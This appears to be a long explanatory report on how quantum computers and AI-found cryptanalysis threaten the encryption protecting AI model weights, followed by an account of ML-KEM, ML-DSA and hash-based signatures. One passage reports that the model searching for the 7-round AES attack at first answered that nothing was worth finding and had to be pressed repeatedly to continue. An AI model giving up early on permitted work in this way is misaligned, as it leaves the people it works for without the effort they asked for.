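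In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* (April 2026), the cryptography engineer Valsorda allowed one microsecond per gate instead. Valsorda used a 2025 circuit that runs AES-128 with 724 logical qubits and 232 sequential T gates, which use up magic states as Toffoli gates do. Finishing within ten years would take about 140 trillion such machines.

Better circuits can reduce this number, and circuits have improved a lot. Sarah D. and Peter C. compare an AES-128 circuit from 2015 that was 110,799 gates deep with a later one that is 731 deep. But even with a circuit that ran all of AES in the time of one gate, the attacker would still need the 2.1 billion machines in the table. Estimates for Shor's algorithm have no comparable lower limit, which is one reason they could fall so far.

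Valsorda also finds that breaking AES-128 takes about 4 × 10²³ times as much work as breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve. This overstates the gap, because the AES figure includes the number of qubits and the elliptic-curve figure doesn't. Including the qubits in both reduces the ratio to about 3 × 10²⁰, which is still enormous.

The US standards agency NIST reasons in a similar way. It uses the cost of searching for an AES key as the yardstick for new post-quantum algorithms, and it limits an attack's depth, meaning the number of gates that run one after another. In 2016 it proposed three limits:

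- 2⁴⁰ gates, roughly what an early quantum computer might manage in a year
- 2⁶⁴ gates, roughly what an ordinary computer can do in sequence in ten years
- 2⁹⁶ gates, roughly what a machine with atom-sized components and light-speed signals could do in a thousand years

Suppose the full search has depth D and uses G gates. To make it *x* times shallower, the attacker needs *x*² machines, each running 1/*x* of the gates, so the total rises to *x*G. Under a depth limit, the total number of gates is therefore G × D divided by the limit. *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026) explains that NIST's original estimate for AES-128 was 2¹⁷⁰ divided by the limit, compared with 2¹⁴³ gates for a classical search. The security company Encryption Consulting gives 2²⁹⁸ divided by the limit for AES-256. NIST later lowered these constants to 2¹⁵⁷ and 2²⁸⁵ because *Implementing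 Grover oracles for quantum key search on AES and LowMC* (2019) had presented shallower circuits.

| Estimate | Cipher | Gates at depth limit 2⁴⁰ | Gates at depth limit 2⁶⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, original | AES-128 | 2¹³⁰ | 2¹⁰⁶ |
| NIST, revised | AES-128 | 2¹¹⁷ | 2⁹³ |
| Karagiannis, T gates only | AES-128 | 2¹¹⁹ | 2⁹⁵ |
| NIST, original | AES-256 | 2²⁵⁸ | 2²³⁴ |
| NIST, revised | AES-256 | 2²⁴⁵ | 2²²¹ |

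The right-hand column has little practical relevance because, at a microsecond per gate, 2⁶⁴ gates in sequence would take 585,000 years, according to Sarah D. and Peter C. At the same speed, 2⁴⁸ gates would take about nine years. With a limit of 2⁴⁸ gates in sequence, NIST's revised formula gives 2¹⁰⁹ gates for an attack on AES-128, about 10²³ times as many as in Gidney's attack on RSA-2048.

Leaving out depth makes AES-128 look much weaker. *Applying Grover's algorithm to AES* (Grassl, Langenberg and colleagues, 2015) gave an early full estimate, with headline figures of 2,953 qubits and 2⁸⁶ gates. In a slide deck, Jaques (2024), a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo, shows how easily readers could misunderstand these figures. The Bitcoin network computes 2⁸⁶ hashes in about 36 hours, but its machines all work at the same time, while most of Grover's gates have to wait for earlier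 ones. Bitcoin's speed therefore doesn't mean that AES-128 is nearly breakable.

NIST, quoted by Valsorda, advises that Grover's algorithm will probably give "little or no advantage in attacking AES" and that all three key sizes can stay in use. *Quantum Security Reference*, a guide for security managers, more cautiously recommends replacing any remaining AES-128 with AES-256. Valsorda objects that this would take effort away from the urgent work of replacing RSA and elliptic curves. AES-256 is a sensible default for new weight files because it takes only a little extra computation, but re-encrypting old AES-128 files can wait.

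### Hash functions, measured boot and hash-based signatures

Grover's search also works against hash functions. Finding an input that matches a given *n*-bit hash takes about (π/4)·2^(*n*/2) steps, so attacking SHA-256 takes as many steps as attacking AES-256. For SHA-256, Karagiannis starts from an older estimate that the attack takes 2^153.8 sequential error-correction cycles. Even if each machine could run for 2⁹⁶ cycles, which is about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ years at a microsecond each, the attacker would need more than 2¹¹⁵ machines.

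Collisions are easier to find, because the attacker can choose both inputs. An ordinary computer needs about 2^(*n*/2) attempts, which is why a hash has to be 256 bits long to give 128 bits of security. A quantum algorithm by Brassard, Høyer and Tapp reduces this to about 2^(*n*/3) steps, but it needs a quantum-readable memory of about that size, which is about 2⁸⁵ entries for SHA-256.

In measured boot, a chip hashes each piece of code before running it and records the result. NVIDIA's GPUs use SHA-384 for firmware hashes, and Grover's search would need 2⁶⁴ times as many steps against SHA-384 as against SHA-256. An attacker therefore couldn't make doctored firmware with the same hash as the real firmware, and would instead forge the elliptic-curve signature on the report that contains the hashes.

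Hash-based signatures avoid that weakness. In the simplest kind, the signer publishes the hashes of a set of secret numbers and signs a message by revealing some of those numbers, with the message determining which ones. A forger would have to work backwards from a hash to a secret number, and Shor's algorithm doesn't help with that.

AI systems have made progress against weakened hash functions. In *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to solve a 15-year-old public challenge. The agents found a collision in six rounds of a reduced version of Keccak, the function behind SHA-3. The standard version has 24 rounds. They also found a collision in seven rounds of AES-128 used as a hash function, in about nine seconds on a laptop. That setting has no secret key, so the result doesn't help anyone decrypt a file.

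### The July 2026 attack on seven rounds of AES

The calculations for AES assume that an attacker can only guess keys, but a mathematical weakness in the cipher could make that assumption false. In July 2026, the AI model Claude Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a shortened version of AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced this result and an attack on HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme.

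AES-128 encrypts 16 bytes at a time in ten rounds. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table called the S-box, moves the bytes around, mixes them in groups of four and adds part of the key. The new attack covers seven rounds. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, describe how it builds on a "meet-in-the-middle" attack from 2013:

1. The attacker gets the victim to encrypt a huge number of chosen inputs under the secret key.
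2. The attacker also builds a table of fingerprints of the patterns that four middle rounds of AES can produce.
3. They guess some of the key bytes in the outer rounds, use them to undo those rounds, and look up the resulting fingerprint in the table. A match means that the guess is probably right.

In the 2013 attack, the attacker had to try all 256 possible values of one of the guessed bytes. Mythos Preview avoided this by using the structure of the S-box, which inverts each byte in a number system with 256 elements and then applies a simple linear step. Because of this structure, if *d* is a value from the table and *g* is the matching value from the victim's data, then *g* = *s*²·*d*⁻¹ ⊕ *s*, where *s* is the unknown byte and ⊕ is addition in that number system. Every *d*⁻¹ is therefore multiplied by the same number, *s*², and shifted by the same amount, *s*. The model devised a fingerprint,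 which it called a Möbius Bridge, that stays the same under any such scaling and shifting, so the attacker no longer needs to guess the byte.

The attack now takes the equivalent of 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 AES encryptions, depending on how one counts, down from 2^99, which makes it 200 to 800 times faster. But it still needs 2^105 chosen inputs. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), a walkthrough of the result, calculates that just transmitting them at one terabyte per second would take roughly 20 trillion years. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter fills only about 2^37 AES blocks, and a thief who steals the file did not choose their contents.

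The full cipher has three more rounds, and the trick can't simply be repeated. Nasr and Carlini show that every other unknown byte passes through the step that mixes groups of four, which destroys the regular pattern. The best attack on all ten rounds is only about four times faster than trying every key.

The search cost about $100,000 in model use. The model's first answers were that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher, and the researcher had to keep telling it to look for something worth publishing. The model found the main idea after three days. Two researchers then spent nearly a month checking the attack, partly by running it on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key.

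The cryptographer Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, considers it more significant that the model found nothing stronger. Aumasson argues that ciphers like AES are safer from AI than public-key schemes because their designers deliberately remove the mathematical structure that an attacker could use. The Möbius Bridge is a partial counterexample, since it depends on such structure in the S-box. Later results still fit the argument. On 2 December 2026, Meta reported an AI-assisted test that detects patterns in four rounds of a weakened AEGIS-128L, a cipher built from AES rounds. Earlier tests had reached two rounds. Meta found no weakness in the full cipher, according to EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026).

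### The key is easier to attack than the file

Owners usually encrypt a weight file's AES key with another key, which is called key wrapping. Many systems keep the wrapped key next to the file, so a thief may well get both.

If the owner wrapped the AES key with RSA-2048, a thief with a large enough quantum computer can decrypt the weights without breaking AES, so replacing AES-128 with AES-256 would make no difference. The thief factors the modulus in the RSA public key, which is often in a certificate that anyone can read, and derives the private key. The private key unwraps the AES key, and an ordinary computer can then decrypt the weights.

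Wrapping the key with another AES-256 key avoids the problem, as long as that second key is also safe. Disk encryption with LUKS can work without any public-key cryptography, because it protects the disk key with a key derived from a passphrase, which already has to be hard to guess. In cloud systems, the master key is often kept in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys. The owner then needs to know how the master key was put there, because customers who supply their own often upload it encrypted with the provider's RSA public key.

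The same risk arises when a key service sends the AES key over TLS with an elliptic-curve exchange and someone records the connection. If a developer sends the same AES key to ten data centres, an attacker who breaks any one of the ten deliveries can read every copy of the file.

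## When could such a machine exist, and does AI bring it closer?

Nobody has publicly shown a quantum computer close to the size needed to break RSA or an elliptic curve. Forecasts for when one will exist run from about 2030 to after 2040. AI has shortened the computation such a machine would run, but it has helped less with the harder job of building one. AI could also make the machine unnecessary by finding new mathematics that breaks the cryptography without a quantum computer. In December 2026, the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. It did not say which algorithms have these weaknesses or whether an attacker would need a quantum computer to exploit them.

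### What the hardware can do

A larger error-correcting code makes a logical qubit more reliable only if the physical qubits' error rate is below a threshold. Above it, the extra qubits add more errors than they remove. In December 2024, Google published results from Willow, a superconducting chip with 105 qubits, whose error rates were clearly below the threshold. Each time the team raised the distance of the surface code by two, the logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14. At distance 7, the largest that fits on the chip, the rate was 0.143% per cycle.

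Gidney's attack on RSA-2048 needs a logical error rate of about 10⁻¹⁵ per cycle. He reaches that at a code distance of 25 by assuming physical qubits that make fewer errors than Willow's. If the logical error rate fell only by a factor of 2.14 each time the distance increased by two, as it does on Willow, the code would need a distance of about 81, and each active logical qubit would take about 13,400 physical qubits instead of 1,352. Better qubits can therefore reduce the number of physical qubits needed as much as better algorithms can.

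Willow also kept a distance-5 logical qubit going for up to a million cycles, about 1.1 seconds, while an ordinary computer decoded the errors as they came in. The qubit only stored a value. An attack on a 256-bit curve would have to compute for about 20 minutes, or more than a billion cycles. In another test, with a simpler code that corrects only one kind of flip, a burst of errors hit many qubits at the same time about every hour. A single run of Gidney's attack lasts about 12 hours, so the machine would have to prevent such bursts or survive them.

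Neutral-atom machines have far more qubits but have done less with them. In 2025, a group at Caltech reported an array of 6,100 atoms, about half as many as the 264-day attack described by Cain and colleagues would use. It controlled the atoms individually but did not run gates between them. A Harvard-led group maintained an array of more than 3,000 atoms for over two hours by continually replacing the ones that escaped.

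In an earlier experiment, in 2023, a Harvard team ran a circuit on 48 logical qubits with 48 CCZ gates, which are equivalent to Toffoli gates. The code they used could detect errors but not correct them, so they discarded the runs where it found errors. This works for a short circuit, but with millions of gates, almost every run would contain an error.

Trapped-ion machines have the most accurate gates. On Helios, a 98-qubit machine that Quantinuum launched in November 2025, a two-qubit gate fails about eight times in 10,000, which is already lower than the one in 1,000 that most attack estimates assume. But Helios has to move and cool its ions between gates, so it is much slower than a superconducting chip.

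| | Demonstrated | Needed for a 256-bit curve |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting qubits on one chip | 105 on Willow (2024), 1,121 on IBM's Condor (2023) | Under 500,000 in total |
| Atoms in one array | 6,100, without gates between them (2025) | 11,961 for a 264-day attack |
| Error-corrected running time | About 1 second, storage only (2024) | 18 to 23 minutes on superconducting qubits |
| Toffoli-type gates on logical qubits | 48, with error detection only (2023) | 70 to 90 million |

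These results are one to three years old, and newer machines may well have surpassed some of them. But the gap in the last row is a factor of more than a million, and running a longer computation also requires improvements to almost every other part of the machine.

### Forecasts

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body for the financial industry, regularly surveys quantum computing specialists. For its 2024 report, Michele Mosca and Marco Piani asked 32 of them how likely a quantum computer was to be able to break RSA-2048 within 24 hours by various dates. Each expert chose a broad probability range. For a machine within ten years, the low ends of those ranges averaged 19% and the high ends 34%. These figures may now be too low, because the experts answered before Gidney lowered the estimate of the qubits needed to break RSA-2048 to under a million in May 2025, and before the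 elliptic-curve estimates of 2026.

In August 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, cited a median forecast of 2040 for quantum computers breaking today's cryptography. The forecast came from Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone. Buterin put the chance of a break before the end of 2030 at about 20%. In November 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it a live possibility that a fault-tolerant quantum computer would run Shor's algorithm before the US presidential election of 2028. He made clear that factoring 15 would count, so this was not a forecast about breaking RSA, though people often quote it as one.

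Companies publish more specific dates. In 2025, IBM announced plans for a machine called Starling in 2029, with 200 logical qubits and 100 million gates, and another called Blue Jay in 2033, with 2,000 logical qubits and a billion gates. Starling would have far too few logical qubits for the 1,200-qubit attack on a 256-bit curve. Blue Jay would have enough, and it might even be able to break P-384, the curve that NVIDIA's GPUs probably use for attestation. Breaking P-384 would take roughly 1,800 logical qubits and 365 million Toffoli gates, which would be tight because IBM counts all gates and each Toffoli is built from several simpler ones. IonQ, which makes trapped-ion machines, is more ambitious and plans to reach two million physical qubits by 2030.

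Roadmaps are partly advertising, but IBM delivered its 1,121-qubit Condor chip in 2023, as promised. It then based its later systems on Heron, a chip with fewer qubits (133) but better ones. A company can meet its target for qubit count and still be far from building a useful machine.

Simple extrapolation gives an equally wide range. If the number of good superconducting qubits doubled every year from Willow's 105, it would reach 500,000 in early 2037. If it doubled every six months, it would get there in early 2031. At the slower rate, halving the number of qubits required brings the date forward by one year, so the twentyfold drop from Gidney and Ekerå's estimate to Gidney's in 2025 brought it forward by a little over four years.

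*NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google brought its recommended date for finishing the switch to post-quantum cryptography forward to 2029, a year before the usual target. The change came in March 2026, the same month that Babbush and colleagues published their estimate for 256-bit curves. Careful organisations also prepare for things they think unlikely, so the deadline isn't a forecast. Still, *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey as warning that viable quantum computers could arrive before 2031, the date many officials are aiming for.

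### The sceptics' case

Quantum computers have so far done poorly at factoring. In 2025, the cryptographers Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus mocked the published records by matching them using a 1981 home computer, an abacus and a dog. They argued that the experimenters had chosen numbers with special properties, or had simplified the circuit using what they already knew about the answer.

Gidney agrees that many of these demonstrations were meaningless but doesn't think the lack of better ones is strong evidence about future progress. Factoring 15 is very easy because multiplying by a constant modulo 15 mostly just swaps bits. By Gidney's count, factoring 21 takes over a hundred times as many two-qubit gates. Factoring records would therefore barely improve for years, until error correction worked well enough to run long circuits, and then much larger numbers would follow quickly. Aaronson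 compares asking for a slightly bigger factoring record to asking the Manhattan Project for a small nuclear explosion in 1943.

If this is right, factoring records would give very little warning. Logical error rates and the number of gates a machine can run on logical qubits would be better indicators.

The mathematician Gil Kalai raises a more fundamental objection. He has long argued that noise in real devices will defeat error correction at scale. Willow's results count against the strongest form of this view, since a larger code made fewer errors. But they don't show that the improvement continues down to an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, and effects like the hourly bursts could stop it.

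A machine with 500,000 qubits would take nearly 5,000 Willow chips, which creates engineering problems. Superconducting qubits need control signals from outside the refrigerator that keeps them near absolute zero, so builders must either fit in an enormous amount of wiring or move some of the electronics inside. The chips also need links good enough for error correction to work across them. None of this looks impossible, but each step takes years of manufacturing work, and a fault found late can mean redesigning the chip.

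### Learned decoders

A decoder is the program that infers errors from the parity measurements. Decoding is a pattern-recognition problem with unlimited simulated training data, so it suits machine learning well.

In November 2024, Google presented AlphaQubit, a neural network trained first on simulated errors and then on measurements from Google's older Sycamore chip. It made 30% fewer errors than correlated matching, a fast standard method, and 6% fewer than a very accurate but slow method based on tensor networks. But AlphaQubit was too slow to keep up with a superconducting chip. AlphaQubit 2 followed in December 2025 and can process each cycle of a surface code in under a microsecond up to distance 11, while Gidney's design uses distance 25.

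Willow's data give a rough estimate of how much a better decoder helps. The 0.143% error rate and the factor of 2.14 come from a neural decoder that processed the data after the experiment. A matching decoder gave 0.171% and 2.04 on the same data. By extrapolation, reaching an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would take distance 87 with the matching decoder and 81 with the neural decoder, which therefore needs about 13% fewer physical qubits. If qubit numbers double every year, that saving is equivalent to about ten weeks of growth.

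A decoder's speed may matter more than its accuracy. Gidney assumes the control system reacts within 10 microseconds, because many gates can't start until the decoder has interpreted an earlier measurement. Willow's real-time decoder took 63 microseconds on average at distance 5. A learned decoder that was fast enough at distance 25 would remove an obstacle, although specialised chips running conventional decoders might do so too.

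### AI-designed circuits and faster arithmetic

AI has had a larger effect on the circuits for Shor's algorithm. A search with language models produced one of the two designs that need fewer than a billion Toffoli gates to break RSA-2048. But these designs mainly make the attack faster, and finishing in three days instead of five would help little if the attacker still had to wait for someone to build a million-qubit machine.

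Shorter circuits also tolerate more errors per gate, but this saves few qubits because the surface code suppresses errors exponentially as its distance grows. With the better qubits that Gidney assumes, a tenfold increase in the tolerable error rate lowers the required distance only from about 25 to 23, which saves around 15% of the physical qubits in each active logical qubit.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply whole numbers and compute Fourier transforms in slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps, as Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Shor's algorithm uses both operations, but there is no good reason to expect the new methods to reduce the resources it needs at real key sizes.

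The improvement in multiplication applies as numbers grow without limit, and such results often ignore enormous fixed overhead. The proof of the previous record, an *n* log *n* method from 2019, only applied to numbers with more than 2^(1729¹²) bits, whereas an RSA-2048 modulus has 2,048. The best factoring circuits use much simpler arithmetic with lookup tables. Gidney's circuit mostly works with remainders modulo many small primes, so it doesn't multiply 2,048-bit numbers directly. A quantum circuit must also be reversible, and a complicated multiplication method produces intermediate results that take up extra qubits until the circuit can erase them.

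The Fourier result is about an ordinary transform, which turns one list of *n* numbers into another. The quantum Fourier transform acts on the amplitudes of a quantum state and uses a different circuit, which already needs very few gates. If the attacker measures the qubits of the exponent one at a time, each needs only about one rotation, with an angle that depends on the earlier results. An exponent of about 1,000 bits therefore needs roughly 1,000 rotations, while the arithmetic needs hundreds of millions of Toffoli gates, so even eliminating the transform's gates would barely change the total.

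### New mathematics

A new attack could change the timetable much more abruptly than better circuits could. A better quantum algorithm might need a far smaller machine, and a good enough classical algorithm would need no quantum computer. AI systems have found new attacks on other kinds of cryptography, including those on HAWK and seven-round AES that Anthropic announced in July 2026. On 30 November the company published theoretical results on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. None of these attacks breaks RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography.

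Two days after the lattice results, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) and ONCD (the White House cyber office) said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". In consultation with the companies, the agencies assessed that recent AI advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in backing the government's call for faster migration.

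At first it was unclear whether the agencies meant the lattice papers. The NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to remove several widely used algorithms. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the NSA's guidance doesn't describe these algorithms as broken or weakened, and that none of them were approved for those networks anyway.

The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told reporters that the discovery was new and valid and concerned different algorithms from those in the lattice papers, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC had learned of the discovery through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He did not expect criminals to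 be able to exploit it.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that it was researchers at the two companies who had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

| Question | Public answer as of 7 December 2026 |
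|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Where do they lie? | In the underlying mathematics, where they "have always existed" |
| Which algorithms do they affect? | Some in current use; none named |
| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Not disclosed |
| How much computing would an attack take? | Not disclosed; both companies and the NCSC say there is no immediate threat |
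| Do they affect NIST's post-quantum standards? | No, according to both companies |
| Are they connected to the lattice papers? | No, according to both companies and the NCSC |

NIST (2026) also said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. But *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that this sentence refers to research reported by Anthropic, apparently the lattice papers, and doesn't seem to address the private disclosures. The assurance that the undisclosed weaknesses don't affect the new standards therefore comes mainly from the two companies, and outside cryptographers can't check it.

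Soghoian also collects the guesses about what the companies found. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, confirmed receiving a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Valsorda inferred from the NSA's list of algorithms that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit curves that runs on ordinary computers. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 was "broken", but noted that cryptographers use this word more broadly than most people. No government or AI company has confirmed any of this.

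A planned change to Google's Chrome browser has added to the speculation. From 15 March 2027, Chrome is due to stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on the P-256 curve, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). In the announcement, Google says it is moving faster on post-quantum cryptography because of "increased urgency" and doesn't mention the discoveries.

More details may be slow to appear. *L'IA menace-t-elle nos systèmes de chiffrement ?* (Claessens, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the US authorities had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend this research. Soghoian, citing a Reuters report from 6 December, says the NSA has already halted it and has proposed that researchers hold security clearances and show the agency any findings first.

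The official responses differ on how much the timetable should change. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to migrate their own systems several years earlier, in the first half of 2027. NIST wants to re-evaluate how long the older algorithms will remain adequate. The NCSC, despite its classified briefing, has kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. The owner of an AI chip still needs to know whether the attack requires a quantum computer. If it does, the hardware forecasts still apply, though a smaller machine might be enough. If it runs on ordinary computers, those forecasts can no longer be used to estimate when the affected keys will fail.

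## Which algorithms are replacing RSA and elliptic curves?

ML-KEM is replacing RSA and elliptic curves in key establishment, and ML-DSA is expected to replace them for most signatures. Both rely on the difficulty of solving large systems of equations that contain small errors. Three other signature schemes, SLH-DSA, LMS and XMSS, use only hash functions and are especially suited to firmware. All five are forms of post-quantum cryptography (PQC), which runs on ordinary computers but is meant to resist attacks by quantum ones. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are about as fast as elliptic curves, but their keys, signatures and ciphertexts are roughly 25 to 50 times larger.

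### NIST's competition

NIST opened a public competition for post-quantum algorithms in 2016 and received 82 candidates, according to its *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024). Cryptographers spent years trying to break them, and some attacks came late. In 2022, Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a signature scheme that had reached the final round, in a weekend on a laptop.

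NIST chose four winners that year and published standards for three of them on 13 August 2024. Kyber became ML-KEM, Dilithium became ML-DSA and SPHINCS+ became SLH-DSA. The fourth, Falcon, is due to become FN-DSA in FIPS 206, but that standard is late. In September 2025, Perlner's *FIPS 206 Status Update* described the draft as basically written and awaiting approval. NIST had still not published it when the software company wolfSSL announced its own Falcon implementation in *wolfCrypt Now Supports Native Falcon anticipating FN-DSA Standardization*.

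In March 2025 NIST also chose HQC, a second method for key establishment, which doesn't depend on lattices. NIST planned to finish that standard in 2027.

A separate contest for more signature schemes is still running. In May 2026, Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026) named nine candidates for its third round, which should last about two years, according to HSToday's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Algorithms for Third Review*. Eight candidates remain because the designers of HAWK, the only lattice scheme among the nine, withdrew it on 29 July after confirming the attack found by Claude Mythos Preview (The Hacker News).

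Of the other eight, UOV, MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA rely on a secret shortcut for solving systems of quadratic equations. UOV-type signatures can be as short as 200 bytes, according to PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025), but UOV itself has public keys of tens of kilobytes. SQIsign uses maps between elliptic curves. In FAEST, MQOM and SDitH, a signature is a proof that the signer knows a secret, which in FAEST is an AES key. Chip designers can't wait for any of these, because even the winners will still have to be standardized after the third round ends.

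### Learning with errors

Suppose someone picks two small secret numbers, *x* = 2 and *y* = 1, and publishes two equations modulo 97:

- 31*x* + 52*y* ≈ 18
- 75*x* + 20*y* ≈ 72

The exact results are 17 and 73, so each published result is off by one. If the published results were exact, anyone could find *x* and *y* with school algebra. Treating them as exact gives *x* = 6 and *y* = 49, which is far from the secret, because elimination multiplies the small errors by large numbers and spreads them over the whole range from 0 to 96.

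An attacker can try every pair of small numbers when there are only two unknowns, but hundreds of unknowns have far too many combinations to try. Recovering the unknowns is called the learning with errors problem, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The best known attacks treat the equations as a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and look for the grid point closest to the published results. No known quantum algorithm does this efficiently at the sizes in use.

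The same two equations can serve as a public key. A sender who wants to send one secret bit goes through these steps:

1. The sender adds the two equations, which gives 9*x* + 72*y* ≈ 90 modulo 97.
2. They add small errors of their own, turning this into 9*x* + 73*y* ≈ 89.
3. To send a 0, they leave the 89 alone. To send a 1, they add 48, about half of 97, and get 40.
4. They send the numbers 9 and 73, along with the 89 or 40.

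The recipient knows *x* and *y* and can compute 9 × 2 + 73 × 1 = 91. Subtracting this from 40 gives 46 modulo 97, which is close to 48, so the bit is 1. Subtracting it from 89 gives −2, which is close to 0, so the bit is 0. The errors have shifted the result by 2, and the scheme works as long as their total stays below about a quarter of the modulus. An eavesdropper doesn't know *x* and *y* and can't tell the two cases apart, provided there are enough unknowns.

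### How ML-KEM agrees on a key

ML-KEM-768, the version that NIST recommends by default, works modulo 3,329. It has 768 secret numbers, each between −2 and 2, in three groups of 256. In each 256-by-256 block of coefficients, every row is the previous row shifted by one place, with the last number moved to the start and its sign reversed, so the first row determines the whole block.

A lattice with this pattern is called a structured lattice. The pattern speeds up the arithmetic and lets one ciphertext carry 256 bits instead of one. FrodoKEM, a scheme of similar strength that doesn't use the pattern, has public keys and ciphertexts of more than 15,000 bytes each. The next section covers whether the pattern also helps an attacker.

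The public key contains 768 results of 12 bits each (1,152 bytes) and a 32-byte seed from which anyone can generate the coefficients, for a total of 1,184 bytes. The ciphertext contains 768 numbers rounded to 10 bits and 256 rounded to 4 bits, for a total of 1,088 bytes.

The "KEM" in the name stands for key-encapsulation mechanism, which works a little differently from Diffie-Hellman. One side generates a key pair and sends the public key. The other side picks a random 256-bit value, encrypts it and sends back the ciphertext. Both sides then hash that value to get the same 32-byte key, which they can use with AES. In TLS, the client's public key and the server's ciphertext fit into the first two messages, so the switch adds no round trips.

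An attacker could try to learn the secret numbers by sending slightly altered ciphertexts and watching which ones fail. To prevent this, the sender has to derive all the "random" errors from the value being encrypted. After decrypting, the recipient repeats the encryption and checks that it gives the same ciphertext. If it doesn't, the recipient produces an unrelated key without reporting an error. NIST puts the chance that an honest exchange fails at 2^−164.8.

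ML-KEM is already widespread. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) lists Chrome, Safari, most web servers, Signal, iMessage and OpenSSH among the software that supports it. ML-DSA is less common so far, because the risk of "harvest now, decrypt later" makes key establishment more urgent.

HQC works similarly to ML-KEM but replaces small numbers with long strings of bits that contain few ones. The sender encodes the message with an error-correcting code. The recipient uses the secret to remove most of the noise, and the code corrects the rest. HQC's messages are several times larger than ML-KEM's, so it is mainly a reserve in case someone breaks lattice-based cryptography.

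### How ML-DSA signs

An ML-DSA signer proves that they know the small secret numbers behind a public key, without revealing them. The toy key from before, with coefficients 31, 52, 75 and 20, shows how:

1. The signer picks random numbers, say 5 and −3, and puts them into the left-hand sides of the two equations. The results are 96 and 24.
2. They round these results and hash them together with the message. The hash determines a small challenge number, say 1.
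3. They multiply the secret (2, 1) by the challenge, add the random numbers and publish the answer, (7, −2).

The verifier puts 7 and −2 into the equations and gets 16 and 0. It then multiplies the public results, 18 and 72, by the challenge and subtracts them, which leaves 95 and 25, each within one of the signer's 96 and 24. In the real scheme, a short hint in the signature ensures that the verifier rounds to the same values as the signer. The verifier then repeats the hash and checks that it gives the same challenge. A forger could easily find large numbers that pass this test, so the verifier also checks that the answer is small.

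Publishing the answer could leak the secret. Suppose the signer picks a random number between −10 and 10 and adds a secret part between −3 and 3. An answer of 13 would reveal that the secret part was 3. The signer therefore discards any answer outside the range −7 to 7 and starts again with a new random number. The remaining answers are all equally likely, whatever the secret part was. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* gives the average number of attempts for ML-DSA-87, the strongest version, as 3.85. Signing time therefore varies between signatures, which matters for chips that must sign within a fixed time.

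FN-DSA also uses a structured lattice. The signer hashes the message to a point in space and uses a secret description of the lattice to find a lattice point close to it. This gives much smaller signatures than ML-DSA. But always choosing the nearest lattice point would gradually reveal the secret, so the signer must choose randomly among nearby points with very precise probabilities. Falcon does this with floating-point arithmetic, which is hard to implement safely on small chips. Verifying a signature takes only whole-number arithmetic. Perlner (2024), in *FIPS 204 Status Update*, expects ML-DSA to become NIST's main signature scheme for general use.

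### Signatures made from hashes

The simplest hash-based signature is Leslie Lamport's one-time signature, from the 1970s. The signer creates a pair of secret numbers for each of the 256 bits of a message's hash and publishes the hashes of all these numbers. To sign a message, the signer reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. The signature takes up 8,192 bytes, and the key is safe for only one message. If the signer uses it for two, a forger has both numbers in about half of the pairs and can start combining them.

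Winternitz signatures save space by hashing each secret 15 times in a chain and publishing only the final value. To sign the digit 5, the signer reveals the value after five hashes, and the verifier hashes it ten more times to reach the published value. Without another safeguard, a forger could hash the revealed value once more and claim that the digit was 6. The signer therefore also signs a checksum that falls whenever a digit rises, and the forger would have to reverse a hash chain to lower it. In the smallest version of SLH-DSA, each of these one-time signatures uses 35 chains of 16-byte values and takes up 560 bytes.

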